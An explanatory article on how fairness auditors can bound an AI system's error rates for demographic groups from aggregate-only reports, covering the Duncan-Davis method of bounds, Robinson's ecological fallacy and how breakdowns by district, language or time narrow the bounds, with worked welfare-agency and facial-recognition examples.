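# Estimating an AI system's error rates by group from published totals

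## What does an auditor see when only totals are published?

A fairness audit checks whether an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others. One basic measure is the group error rate, the share of decisions about members of one demographic group that were wrong. To calculate it, an auditor needs to know whether each decision was wrong and which group the person belonged to. Outside auditors often know neither and have to work from an aggregate-only report, which gives counts or rates for whole populations but no individual records.

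Ecological inference means working out how individuals or groups behave from aggregate data. *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Tam Cho and Manski, 2008) described the problem as nearly a century old and uses American elections as its running example. Because the ballot is secret, a researcher who wants to know how black and white citizens voted has only each precinct's vote totals and racial make-up. In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed that such totals set lower and upper limits on a group's rate, though they don't determine the rate itself. An AI auditor needs to know how far apart those limits are and whether the totals are right.

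### One report and its empty cells

An imaginary welfare agency uses a model to flag benefit claims as fraudulent. Its annual report lists 100,000 decisions, 3,000 of them wrong. Everyone belongs to exactly one of two groups, and the report also lists the number of decisions about each: 88,000 for group A and 12,000 for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | ? | ? | 3,000 |
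| Right decisions | ? | ? | 97,000 |
| Total | 88,000 | 12,000 | 100,000 |

The numbers along the edges of the table are the marginal totals, the sums of its rows and columns. The agency has not published the inner cells. The bottom row also gives the composition, the share of people subject to the system who belong to each group, which here is 88% and 12%. If the inner cells were filled in, the table would be a cross-tabulation, and an auditor could calculate each group's error rate with one division.

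An auditor would need only one more number to work out each group's error rate because, as Tam Cho and Manski point out, anyone who knows the totals and one inner cell of a two-by-two table can get the other three cells by subtraction. If 360 of the wrong decisions were about group B, then 2,640 were about group A, and both groups have an error rate of 3%. If 1,500 were about group B, its error rate is 12.5% and group A's is 1.7%. Both cases match the published totals, so an auditor who sees only those totals can't tell whether the system errs equally often about both groups or more than seven times as often about group B.

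### Error rates and base rates

A wrong decision is either a false positive, where the model flags an honest claim, or a false negative, where it misses a fraudulent one. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the 3,000 wrong decisions consist of 1,900 false positives and 1,100 false negatives. The gap in the last row is calculated from the version of the table with 1,500 errors about group B.

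| Term | Meaning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | share of all decisions that were wrong | 3,000 ÷ 100,000 = 3% |
| False positive rate | share of honest claims that the model flagged | 1,900 ÷ 95,000 = 2% |
| False negative rate | share of fraudulent claims that the model missed | 1,100 ÷ 5,000 = 22% |
| Base rate | share of claims that really are fraudulent | 5,000 ÷ 100,000 = 5% |
| Gap | one group's rate minus another's, in percentage points | 12.5% − 1.7% = 10.8 points |

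To find a group's own rates, the auditor does the same calculations on that group's claims alone. With more than two groups, there are several gaps between group rates. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) uses the largest, which is the highest group rate minus the lowest.

*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives these standard definitions and warns about the plain error rate. A model that always predicts "no fatal accident" is nearly always right but useless. If the welfare agency switched its model off and flagged nobody, it would miss every fraud, yet its error rate would rise only from 3% to 5%.

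Base rates can push false positive and false negative rates in opposite directions. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) repeats an example from Grant (2023) about predicting who will reoffend. Professional thieves reoffend 90% of the time and amateurs 10%. One group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. The predictor predicts that every professional will reoffend and no amateur will. In the mostly professional group, the false positive rate is 53% and the false negative rate is 1%. In the other group, the two rates are reversed. Yet the predictor gets 11 of 110 people wrong in each group, an error rate of 10%. An auditor who recovered only the overall error rate for each group would miss the differences in false positive and false negative rates.

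### Why the group labels are missing

All of these group measures need a label for each person, and often nobody has one. Tomar writes that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or their records are inconsistent. In some settings, labels are missing more often for one group than for another. Sometimes the operator discards the raw data. London's Metropolitan Police scans the faces of passers-by against a watchlist and, according to its October 2025 statement *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who is not wanted. This leaves little data for anyone who later wants to count the scanned faces by ethnicity.

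Data may also be missing for legal reasons. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank whose lending model uses applicants' savings and occupation. Data protection rules such as the EU's GDPR restrict what the bank may collect about ethnicity, so it cannot tell from its own files whether the model favours one ethnic group. The census records ethnicity and occupation but no loan decisions, so neither source links ethnicity to those decisions. An outside auditor has even less information, often seeing the model's decisions but no applicant data from the bank. Yet some of the same governments now require audits. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, mandates independent bias audits of AI used in employment decisions.

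Some operators have data but withhold it. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, accuses the Metropolitan Police of withholding the data that outsiders would need to check its claims about facial recognition. Withholding can also have a legitimate purpose. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists aggregation among the recognised ways to protect people's privacy. Aggregation makes individuals harder to identify, but it also removes the inner cells from the table.

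A request for the figures can also fail because of its wording. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked Britain's welfare department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, the legal term for traits such as race, sex and disability. The department gave no rates and replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That answer does not rule out a model whose output a member of staff reviews before a claim is referred.

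### Robinson's warning about comparing places

Without labels, an auditor can still compare error rates across districts. But a higher error rate in districts where more of group B lives does not show that the system makes errors at a higher rate for group B, as Robinson established in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950).

Robinson used 1930 US census figures for people aged ten and over. Across the Census Bureau's nine regions, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Among individuals, the correlation between being black and being illiterate was 0.203. The individual link was real (about 16% of black people in the table were illiterate, against just under 3% of white people), but the regional figures made it look nearly perfect.

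For immigrants, the regional and individual correlations even had opposite signs. Regions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.619), but foreign-born individuals were more likely to be illiterate than native-born ones (0.118). This can happen when immigrants settle mostly in regions where the native-born read well.

The two correlations can differ because the regional one depends only on the marginal totals of each region's table, while the individual one depends on the inner cells, which are left empty. Many different sets of inner cells fit the same margins. The regional correlation also depends on how the regions are drawn. When Robinson used states instead of the nine larger regions, it fell from 0.946 to 0.773. So an operator that merges small districts into large ones before publishing may make a pattern look stronger even though no decision has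 changed.

An auditor can make the same mistake with published totals. District X has 10,000 decisions, 3,000 of them about group B, and an error rate of 5%. District Y has 10,000 decisions, 500 of them about group B, and an error rate of 2%. The district with more decisions about group B has more errors, but all 500 errors in X and all 200 in Y could have been about group A, in which case the system made no errors about group B. An auditor who concludes from these totals that the system has a higher error rate for group B commits the ecological fallacy, a term that *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* dates to 1958.

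Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot stand in for correlations between individuals, but published totals can still set limits on a group's error rate. The welfare agency made 3,000 wrong decisions in all, so at least 9,000 of its 12,000 decisions about group B were right.

### Four shapes of report

How much an auditor can do depends on which numbers the operator publishes. The least detailed report is one overall table, like the welfare agency's, with all four inner cells missing. Many such reports also leave out the composition. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives the headline result of a facial recognition trial by London's rail police as more than 500,000 faces scanned and one false match. From such figures, an auditor cannot fill in even the bottom row of the table. The auditor has to get the composition from another source,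 such as a census, but the people counted in the census may not be the people who walked past the camera.

Other operators publish separate totals for each stratum, meaning each district, language, month or other unit that has its own line in the report. Every stratum then has its own two-by-two table, and every one of those tables lacks its inner cells. For stratum *i*, write $e_i$ for the published error rate, $s_i$ for group B's share of the decisions, and $b_i$ and $a_i$ for the unknown error rates of groups B and A. Then

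$$e_i = s_i b_i + (1 - s_i)\, a_i .$$

Each district's totals give one equation with two unknowns, the error rates of the two groups. Ten districts give ten equations and twenty unknowns. Tam Cho and Manski point out that each new precinct adds one equation and two unknowns, so collecting data from more precincts does not make up for the missing equations.

A report can also look much more forthcoming and still omit the errors. Suppose the agency publishes, for each group, the decision rate (the share of claims that the model flagged) and the base rate. For group B it flagged 960 of 12,000 claims, or 8%, and 900 were really fraudulent, or 7.5%. Those two figures sit reassuringly close together. The missing cells are the ones that cross the model's decision with the truth inside each group: frauds flagged, frauds missed, honest claims flagged and honest claims cleared. *Affirmative Action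 vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) contains formulas that show exactly what is lacking. Both need the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of flagged claims that really were fraudulent:

$$\text{false positive rate} = (1-\text{PPV}) \times \frac{\text{decision rate}}{1-\text{base rate}}$$

$$\text{false negative rate} = 1 - \text{PPV} \times \frac{\text{decision rate}}{\text{base rate}}$$

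The same published rates are consistent with different error rates for group B. If half the flags on group B were correct, the false positive rate is 4.3% and the model missed 47% of the frauds. If 80% were correct, the false positive rate is 1.7% and the model missed 15%.

The last shape is the reverse, where the operator publishes the number of errors for each group but not the number of decisions. Suppose the agency reports 800 wrong decisions about group B and 2,200 about group A. This completes the top row of the table, but the number of right decisions and the column totals are still missing, so an auditor can't calculate either group's error rate. If 12,000 of the 100,000 decisions were about group B, its error rate is 6.7%, compared with 2.5% for group A. If 40,000 were, its error rate is 2%, compared with 3.7% for group A. The two rates are equal when group B's share of the decisions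 matches its share of the errors, which is 26.7%. Group B has the higher error rate if its share of the decisions is below that, and the lower rate if it is above.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported in October 2025 that the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system had scanned more than three million faces in a year and wrongly flagged 10 people, eight of them black. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. On the counts alone, black people had the higher rate of false alerts that year unless they made up at least four-fifths of the faces scanned. How much higher depends on the share of scanned faces that were black, which those figures don't include. London's census is an unreliable substitute because the force concentrates its cameras in areas with more crime.

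## How do the Duncan-Davis bounds work?

Duncan and Davis's method needs three numbers: how many decisions a system made, how many were wrong, and how many were about the group. For the welfare agency, these are 100,000, 3,000 and 12,000. To find the limits on group B's error rate, an auditor works out the fewest and the most of the 3,000 errors that could have been about group B.

Group B had at most 3,000 errors, because the system made only 3,000 in total. It could also have had none, because all 3,000 could have been in the 88,000 decisions about group A. Since 12,000 decisions were about group B, its error rate is between 0 and 25%. Group A could likewise have had between 0 and 3,000 errors in its 88,000 decisions, a rate between 0 and 3.4%.

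If errors were much more common, the sizes of the groups would matter too. If the agency had made 90,000 errors, at most 12,000 could be about group B, since the agency made only 12,000 decisions about that group. At least 2,000 would have to be about group B, since the agency made only 88,000 decisions about the other group.

To write this as a formula, let $N$ be the number of decisions, $E$ the number of errors, $n$ the number of decisions about group B, and $X$ the unknown number of errors about group B. Then

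$$\max\bigl(0,\; E-(N-n)\bigr) \;\le\; X \;\le\; \min(n,\; E).$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the lowest and highest error rates that group B can have. These are the Duncan-Davis bounds, and many authors call the technique the method of bounds. Some operators publish percentages without counts, and the formula works for them too. With an overall error rate $e$ and a share $s$ of decisions about group B, group B's error rate $b$ satisfies

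$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{e-(1-s)}{s}\right) \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{e}{s}\right).$$

### Why the totals allow nothing narrower

No calculation can get a narrower range from the same totals. For any number of errors $X$ about group B, subtraction gives the rest of the table: $E-X$ errors about group A, $n-X$ right decisions about group B, and $N-n-E+X$ right decisions about group A. All four cells are non-negative exactly when $X$ is within the two limits. Every whole number within those limits therefore gives a table that could be the true one, and a narrower range would exclude some of these tables without any evidence against them.

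Statisticians call bounds sharp when narrowing them would require more data or assumptions. Partial identification means that the data and stated assumptions allow a set of values rather than just one.

The same rule holds for any two events. If 3% of decisions are wrong and 12% are about group B, the share that are both wrong and about group B is at most 3%, the smaller of the two figures. It is at least 3% + 12% − 100%, or zero if that sum is negative, as it is here. These limits are called the Fréchet inequalities. *Bias in Ecological Regression* (Ansolabehere and Rivers, 1995) derives the Duncan-Davis bounds from them by dividing the limits on the overlap by the group's share of decisions. With the agency's figures, dividing the upper limit of 3% by 12% gives the same 25%.

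Waiting for more decisions doesn't narrow the bounds either. If the agency's next report repeats this year's proportions, the two years together have 200,000 decisions, 6,000 errors and 24,000 decisions about group B, and the upper bound is still 25%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates identification problems like this one from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows. An identification problem stays the same size until someone collects a different kind of data.

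### Working women in Chicago, 1940

Duncan and Davis demonstrated the method on figures for employed women in Chicago, which Tam Cho and Manski reproduce. The totals are the numbers of white and nonwhite women and the number who worked in domestic service. The inner cells below show the ranges those totals allow.

| | Domestic service | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,073 to 33,674 | 348,578 to 376,179 | 382,252 |
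| Nonwhite | 0 to 27,601 | 0 to 27,601 | 27,601 |
| Total | 33,674 | 376,179 | 409,853 |

There were 33,674 domestic workers and only 27,601 nonwhite women, so at least 6,073 of the domestic workers, and at most all of them, were white. The share of white women in domestic service was therefore between 1.6% and 8.8%. For nonwhite women, the totals allow any share from 0 to 100%, so the table gives no information about how common domestic service was among them.

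The two ranges for domestic service are equally wide, though, when measured in numbers of women. Each spans 27,601 women, because adding one nonwhite domestic worker means removing one white domestic worker. But 27,601 is 7.2% of the white women and 100% of the nonwhite women. In percentage terms, the smaller group's interval is always wider, by exactly the ratio of the group sizes. White women outnumbered nonwhite women by about 14 to 1, so the interval for nonwhite women is about 14 times as wide. This is a problem for fairness audits, which often set out to protect the smaller group.

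The width of the interval, counted in people, equals the smallest of the four marginal totals. In Chicago that was the number of nonwhite women, and in the welfare agency's table it is the 3,000 errors. The interval is therefore narrower when an AI system makes few errors, and for group B it is 25 points wide instead of 100.

### From two rates to a gap

An auditor can calculate the limits on the gap between the groups from the two intervals. The largest gap is group B's highest rate minus group A's lowest, or 25 points, and the smallest is group B's lowest rate minus group A's highest, or −3.4 points.

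Subtracting the ends of the two intervals like this does not make the range too wide, because the two extremes occur together. Each error that moves to group B comes off group A's count, so the table that gives group B as many errors as possible also gives group A as few as possible. Ansolabehere and Rivers make the same point about voting, where support among black voters is at its highest possible level when support among white voters is at its lowest. In many other problems the extremes cannot occur together, and the same subtraction gives a range that is too wide.

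| Errors about group B | Group B's rate | Group A's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.4% | −3.4 points |
| 360 | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| 1,500 | 12.5% | 1.7% | +10.8 points |
| 3,000 | 25% | 0% | +25 points |

The range from −3.4 to +25 extends further on the positive side only because 3,000 errors are a larger fraction of group B's 12,000 decisions than of group A's 88,000. It therefore doesn't indicate that the system probably treats group B worse. The auditor would have calculated the same range from the same totals even if every error had been about group A. Nothing in the totals makes the midpoint, 10.8 points, a better estimate than any other value in the range.

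### Two things a single table can't show

The row with a gap of zero shows equal error rates, which are possible for any such table. If both groups have the same error rate, it must equal the overall rate, $e$. Group B then has $e \times n$ errors and group A has $e \times (N-n)$, which add up to $E$. Since $e$ is between 0 and 100%, neither group has a negative number of errors or more errors than decisions. (If $e \times n$ isn't a whole number, rounding it moves less than one error from one group to the other.) An auditor who has only one table therefore can't prove a disparity from it. The auditor can't prove equality either, unless the system was always right or always wrong. Separate totals for many districts can sometimes rule out equal rates overall.

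The other difficulty is that the lower bounds are usually zero. A group's lower bound is above zero only if the errors outnumber the decisions about everyone else, because otherwise all the errors could have been in those other decisions. So if a system makes fewer errors than there are decisions about each group, both lower bounds are zero, and the auditor can't show that a given group suffered even one error.

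This is normal for an AI system that works tolerably well. At an overall error rate of 3%, a group has a lower bound above zero only if it makes up more than 97% of the people subject to the system. Whenever fewer than half of all decisions are wrong, only a majority group can have a lower bound above zero. If the agency had made 15,000 errors, for example, group A's error rate would be at least 3.4%, while group B's could be anything from 0 to 100%.

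Common harms are easier to bound. Suppose 95,000 of the agency's 100,000 claimants waited more than a month for a decision. Group A has only 88,000 claimants, so at least 7,000 of group B's 12,000 claimants (58%) waited that long.

### What a wide interval is still good for

Even when the lower bound is zero, the upper bound limits how high the group's error rate can be. For a system with few errors, the upper bound is the overall error rate divided by the group's share of decisions.

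| Overall error rate | Highest rate for a group with 50% of decisions | With 12% of decisions | With 3% of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 25% | 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 8.3% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

A regulator who tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points could use the totals alone to pass a system with an overall error rate of 0.1%, even for a group that accounts for only 3% of decisions. But the regulator could never fail a system using only the totals of one table, because those totals are always consistent with a gap of zero.

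However, the regulator would have to accept a standard in percentage points, because the bounds put no ceiling on the ratio between two groups' rates when all the errors could have fallen on one of them. The Metropolitan Police, for example, had 10 false alerts in more than three million face scans. If a group made up a tenth of the faces, its rate of false alerts was at most about one in 30,000. That rate is very low, but it doesn't address the concern that most of those alerts fell on black people.

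An auditor can also use the bounds to check other people's claims about a system. If a campaigner claims that the welfare model gets 30% of group B's cases wrong, the claim must be false, because it would take 3,600 errors and the model made only 3,000. Claims about both groups must also be consistent with each other. Error rates of 10% for group B and 3% for group A are each possible, but they can't both be true, because they would add up to 3,840 errors.

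### Why report the bounds before an estimate?

Many users of an audit will want a point estimate, meaning a single figure, for each group. Tam Cho and Manski argue that researchers should first work out what the data show without any assumptions, then add them one at a time, starting with the most plausible, so that readers can see how much of the answer comes from each.

Their example shows what can happen when researchers don't compute the bounds. In one precinct, 150 black and 350 white voters cast 300 votes for the Democrat. In a second, 350 black and 430 white voters cast 400. One researcher assumes that each racial group voted the same way in both precincts, and calculates that 19% of black voters chose the Democrat. Another assumes that black and white voters in the same precinct voted alike, and calculates 60% for black voters in the first precinct and 51% in the second. Both sets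 of figures match the totals. The Duncan-Davis bounds on black support run from 0 to 100% in each precinct, so computing them would have shown both researchers that their estimates depended on their assumptions.

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" says that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. Bounds that rest on the totals alone are therefore among the most credible inferences. Researchers who disagree about other assumptions can still accept them, and Manski calls this shared ground a "domain of consensus". That seems especially useful in an audit, where the operator and its critics have opposite reasons to prefer one assumption over another but can both accept the bounds if they accept the totals.

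Critics usually complain that people can agree on the bounds because the bounds are so uninformative. Ansolabehere and Rivers write that the bounds are rarely narrow enough to be much use, and Tam Cho and Manski concede that tight bounds on every group are rare in practice. Ansolabehere and Rivers also tested the alternative of ecological regression, a standard method that fits a straight line through the totals for different places and uses the line to estimate each group's rate.

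One of their tests used voter turnout in a 1982 election in Lee County, South Carolina, where public records show who voted. Actual turnout was 50.5% among black registered voters and 60.1% among white ones, a gap of −9.6 points. The regression gave a precise but badly wrong estimate of −2.7 points, less than a third of the gap's true size. The bounds, which combined the totals of separate precincts, ran from −63 to +63 points, so they contained the true gap but were too wide to be of much use.

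The bounds were more informative for a rarer outcome. Using Robinson's 1930 census data by state, Ansolabehere and Rivers estimated illiteracy among foreign-born white people by regression and got about −10%, which is impossible. The bounds ran from 0 to 17%, and the true rate was 9.9%. A researcher who had calculated the bounds first would have known to reject the estimate. AI errors are usually closer to illiteracy than to turnout in how rare they are, since most systems are right far more often than wrong.

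### From a numerical example to a general theory

The logic behind the bounds is about a century older than Duncan and Davis's 1953 article. Manski credits the logician George Boole with suggesting it in 1854 and the probability theorist Maurice Fréchet with formalising it in 1951. Duncan and Davis applied it to ecological inference through a worked example in a two-page article in the *American Sociological Review*. On the pages just before it, the statistician Leo Goodman set out the conditions under which ecological regression gives the right answer. Most later researchers sought point estimates, although Goodman had warned that those conditions were very special.

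Bounds had a similar reception elsewhere in statistics. In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested treating missing survey answers cautiously, by working out how large an error they could cause if nobody knew why they were missing. By 1977 Cochran had backed away from the idea because the figures it produced were too large to be useful. According to Manski, economists began to study partial identification systematically only in the 1990s.

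Part of that work started from a different problem. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, considered a data set in which up to some known share of the records, $\lambda$, is corrupt, and nobody knows which records those are. If a fraction $Q$ of all the records has some property, they proved that the fraction among the sound records lies between

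$$\frac{Q-\lambda}{1-\lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{Q}{1-\lambda},$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. Put group B in place of the sound records, so that $1-\lambda$ is its share of decisions and $Q$ is the overall error rate, and these are the Duncan-Davis bounds. Horowitz and Manski proved that their bounds are sharp. They also pointed out that nobody can reject the hypothesis that the sound records look just like the whole data set, which is the same reason that equal error rates fit every table. *Econometrica* published the finished work as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995).

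Cross and Manski (2000) then solved the problem for any number of groups in *Regressions, Short and Long*. They were thinking of a researcher who combines election returns with census data, much as an auditor might combine an operator's error totals with census data.

With more than two groups, the two-group formula still gives the bounds for any one group if all the others are combined into a second group. Suppose the welfare agency's decisions divide into 70,000 about group A, 12,000 about group B and 18,000 about group C, with 3,000 errors in all. The highest possible error rates are then 4.3% for group A, 25% for group B and 16.7% for group C. The new difficulty is that the three groups' errors must add up to 3,000, so a higher rate in one group lowers the maximum for the others. If group B's error rate is 15%, it accounts for 1,800 errors, and group C's rate can be no higher than 6.7%.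 Three separate intervals would not show this constraint.

Cross and Manski showed that the possible combinations of rates form a solid shape with a finite number of corners, which a computer can list. For yes-or-no outcomes, each corner comes from ranking the groups and assigning errors in that order, filling each group before moving on to the next. The largest gap between two groups comes from putting one first and the other last. Putting group B first and group C last assigns all 3,000 errors to group B, and the gap (B minus C) is 25 points. The reverse order gives −16.7 points.

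Some harms vary in size, such as the number of days a claimant waits for money. *Generalization of a Result on "Regressions, Short and Long"* (Molinari and Peski, 2006) extends the exact calculation to outcomes with infinitely many possible values. All these results treat the totals as exact, which is reasonable if the operator counted every decision. If the composition comes from a sample survey, the bounds have a margin of error, and *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) cites Fan and colleagues (2016) on how to allow for it.

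## How much do breakdowns by place or language narrow the bounds?

Overall totals can never prove that an AI system treats two groups unequally, but separate totals for each place or language sometimes can. For example, the welfare agency could break down its 100,000 decisions and 3,000 errors by district.

| | Decisions | About group B | About group A | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
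| District 1 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 15% |
| District 2 | 30,000 | 2,400 | 27,600 | 600 | 2% |
| District 3 | 60,000 | 600 | 59,400 | 900 | 1.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 12,000 | 88,000 | 3,000 | 3% |

The auditor works out the fewest and the most errors that could have been about group B in each district, adds up the minimums and maximums separately, and divides each total by the 12,000 decisions about group B. In District 1, only 1,000 decisions were about group A, so at least 500 of the 1,500 errors were about group B, and all 1,500 could have been. In District 2, the range is 0 to 600. The range is the same in District 3, because the agency made only 600 decisions about group B there.

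Altogether, group B had between 500 and 2,700 errors, and group A had the rest. The single table allowed anything from 0 to 3,000.

| | One overall table | Three districts |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's error rate | 0 to 25% | 4.2% to 22.5% |
| Group A's error rate | 0 to 3.4% | 0.3% to 2.8% |
| Gap (B minus A) | −3.4 to +25 points | +1.3 to +22.2 points |

Every value in the new range for the gap is positive. If the totals are right, the auditor has therefore proved, without seeing any individual records, that group B's error rate is higher than group A's.

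In symbols, let district $i$ have $N_i$ decisions, $E_i$ errors and $n_i$ decisions about group B. Then group B's overall error rate $b$ satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\,E_i-(N_i-n_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i n_i} \;\le\; b \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i \min(n_i,\,E_i)}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

The auditor has to add counts across districts, because a plain average of the districts' percentages gives the wrong answer. Group B's highest possible rates in the three districts are 16.7%, 25% and 100%, which average 47%, more than twice the correct upper bound. The 100% comes from District 3, which has only 5% of group B's decisions.

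Adding up the districts' extremes doesn't make the range too wide. Tam Cho and Manski explain that one precinct's totals restrict the groups within that precinct but not those in any other. Group B's errors can therefore be at their highest in all three districts at once, or at their lowest in all three. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that the combined bounds on the gap are sharp.

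### Which districts narrow the range?

The range for group B's errors shrank by 800, from 3,000 to 2,200. District 1 accounts for 500 of that, because its errors outnumber its decisions about group A by 500. This raises group B's lower bound from 0 to 500, and without it the auditor could not tell which group has the higher error rate. District 3 accounts for the other 300, because its 900 errors outnumber its 600 decisions about group B, which lowers group B's upper bound by 300.

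District 2's figures don't narrow the bounds. The district had 2,400 decisions about group B and 27,600 about group A, with 600 errors in total, so all of the errors could have been about group A or all about group B, as in the overall table.

The same test works for any stratum of a system that is usually right. If a stratum has fewer errors than decisions about each group, its totals don't narrow the bounds. If every stratum is like that, the auditor gets the same bounds as from the single table, however many strata the operator publishes.

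When error rates are low, a stratum therefore narrows the bounds only if almost everyone in it belongs to the same group. If its error rate is 3%, one of the groups has to make up less than 3% of it, and if its error rate is 0.1%, less than 0.1%. District 1 narrowed the bounds even though a tenth of its decisions were about group A, but only because its error rate was 15%. If the model had made 300 errors there instead of 1,500, any split of those errors between the groups would have been possible.

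A low overall error rate keeps the range for the gap narrow even before any breakdown, but it also makes it harder to tell from a breakdown which group is worse off. Robinson's 1930 census data on illiteracy are an example. Ansolabehere and Rivers combined the totals for 48 states and the District of Columbia and found that between 0 and 41% of black people were illiterate, compared with between 0 and 5% of everyone else. The gap could have been anything from −5 to +37 points, so even with totals from 49 places they could not tell whether it was positive. The true gap was 14 points.

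### Smaller units, and what happens when an operator merges them

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, King (1997) recommends using the smallest units available, even when the researcher only wants a figure for the whole area. He argues that the bounds were considered useless partly because scholars had calculated them from pooled totals.

King's example covers voter turnout in 250 precincts of a Pennsylvania state senate district in 1990. From the pooled totals, Hispanic turnout could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%. Combining the bounds from each precinct narrowed that range to 0.1–43.7%, and narrowed the range for everyone else from 20–37% to 29.5–36.5%. One of the most useful precincts was 88% Hispanic and had a turnout of only 19%, which put Hispanic turnout there between 7% and 21%. But it was still unclear which group had the higher turnout across the district, since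 Hispanic turnout could have been anywhere from about 36 points lower than everyone else's to 14 points higher.

Splitting a stratum can narrow the bounds but can't widen them, because the larger unit's totals are the sums of the smaller units' totals. Merging strata can therefore widen the bounds. If the welfare agency reported Districts 1 and 2 as one region, that region would have 2,100 errors, 11,400 decisions about group B and 28,600 about group A. All the errors could then have been in decisions about group A, so the lower bound on the gap would fall from +1.3 to −3.4 points, and the auditor could no longer prove a disparity.

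Merging Districts 2 and 3 instead would loosen the bounds less. The upper bound on group B's rate would return to 25%, but the gap would still be at least +1.3 points because District 1 would still be separate. An auditor who can ask for only one extra line in a report should therefore ask for the stratum where errors are most likely to outnumber the members of one of the groups.

### Months, languages and bad days

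Many operators report by month or quarter, but these breakdowns usually narrow the bounds much less than breakdowns by district. People often live near others of their own group, but one group rarely has a reason to claim benefits mostly in a particular month. If the agency's decisions were spread evenly over the year, each month would have 1,000 decisions about group B and roughly 7,333 about group A. A month would need more than 1,000 errors to narrow the bounds at all, and the agency made only 3,000 errors in the whole year.

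If group B makes up the same share of decisions every month, say 12%, the auditor also can't use monthly totals to rule out a gap of zero, however much the overall error rate changes from month to month. Equal error rates for the two groups within each month always fit that month's totals, and when B's share is constant, they give equal rates for the year.

A breakdown by language can separate groups much better, but often for only part of a group. Suppose 4,000 claimants used a form in a minority language, 3,900 of them from group B, and the model got 320 of these cases wrong. Only 100 of the claimants were from group A, so between 220 and 320 of the errors were in group B's cases. The error rate for members of group B who used that form was therefore between 5.6% and 8.2%.

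But the other 8,100 members of group B used the majority-language form, and the 2,680 errors among people who used that form could all have been about members of group B or all about members of group A. The error rate for group B as a whole could still be anything from 1.8% to 25%, and the gap anything from −1.3 to +25 points. Applying the narrow range to the rest of group B would require an extra assumption, which is doubtful if the model handles text in one language worse than in another.

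Breakdowns by time can still be useful when errors come in bursts. Suppose a faulty update made the model wrongly flag all 2,000 claims it processed on one day, 240 of them from group B. The auditor then knows exactly how many of that day's errors were about each group. Only the split of the year's other 1,000 errors is uncertain. Group B's error rate is therefore between 2% and 10.3%, and the gap is between −1.1 and +8.3 points. That range is less than half as wide as the one from the three districts, although it doesn't show which group had the higher rate.

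### Measuring how well the strata separate the groups

The width of the range for the gap depends on the smallest marginal total in each stratum. Those totals are 1,000 in District 1 (decisions about group A), 600 in District 2 (errors) and 600 in District 3 (decisions about group B), which add up to 2,200. Elzayn and colleagues' formula for the width, rewritten in counts, gives

$$2{,}200 \times \left(\frac{1}{12{,}000}+\frac{1}{88{,}000}\right) = 20.8 \text{ points}.$$

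An auditor who doesn't yet have the errors for each stratum can't use this formula, but can still work out how wide the range might be from the composition alone. For this, Elzayn and colleagues define the group aggregation ratio, written $\gamma$, as the variance of composition between strata divided by the total variance of group membership:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of group B's share across strata}}{\text{variance of membership across individuals}}.$$

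To calculate the total variance, count each person in group B as 1 and everyone else as 0. With 12% in group B, the variance is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. For the variance between strata, take the squared difference between each district's share and the overall 12%, and weight it by the district's share of all decisions. The districts' shares are 90%, 8% and 1%, so

$$\gamma = \frac{0.1(0.78)^2 + 0.3(0.04)^2 + 0.6(0.11)^2}{0.1056} = \frac{0.0686}{0.1056} = 0.65.$$

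A more intuitive way to get the same ratio is to subtract two percentages. The average member of group B lives in a district where 69% of decisions are about group B, and the average member of group A lives in one where 4% are. The difference is 65 points, or 0.65. The ratio is 0 when every stratum has the same composition, as with the months, and 1 when every stratum contains only one group.

Elzayn and colleagues prove that the range for the gap can't be wider than $2(1-\gamma)$, because the uncertainty in a stratum can't exceed the size of its smaller group. If group B's share of the stratum is $s$, the smaller group's share is at most $2s(1-s)$, which is twice the variance of membership inside the stratum. Adding up these limits across strata gives twice the part of the variance that the breakdown doesn't explain.

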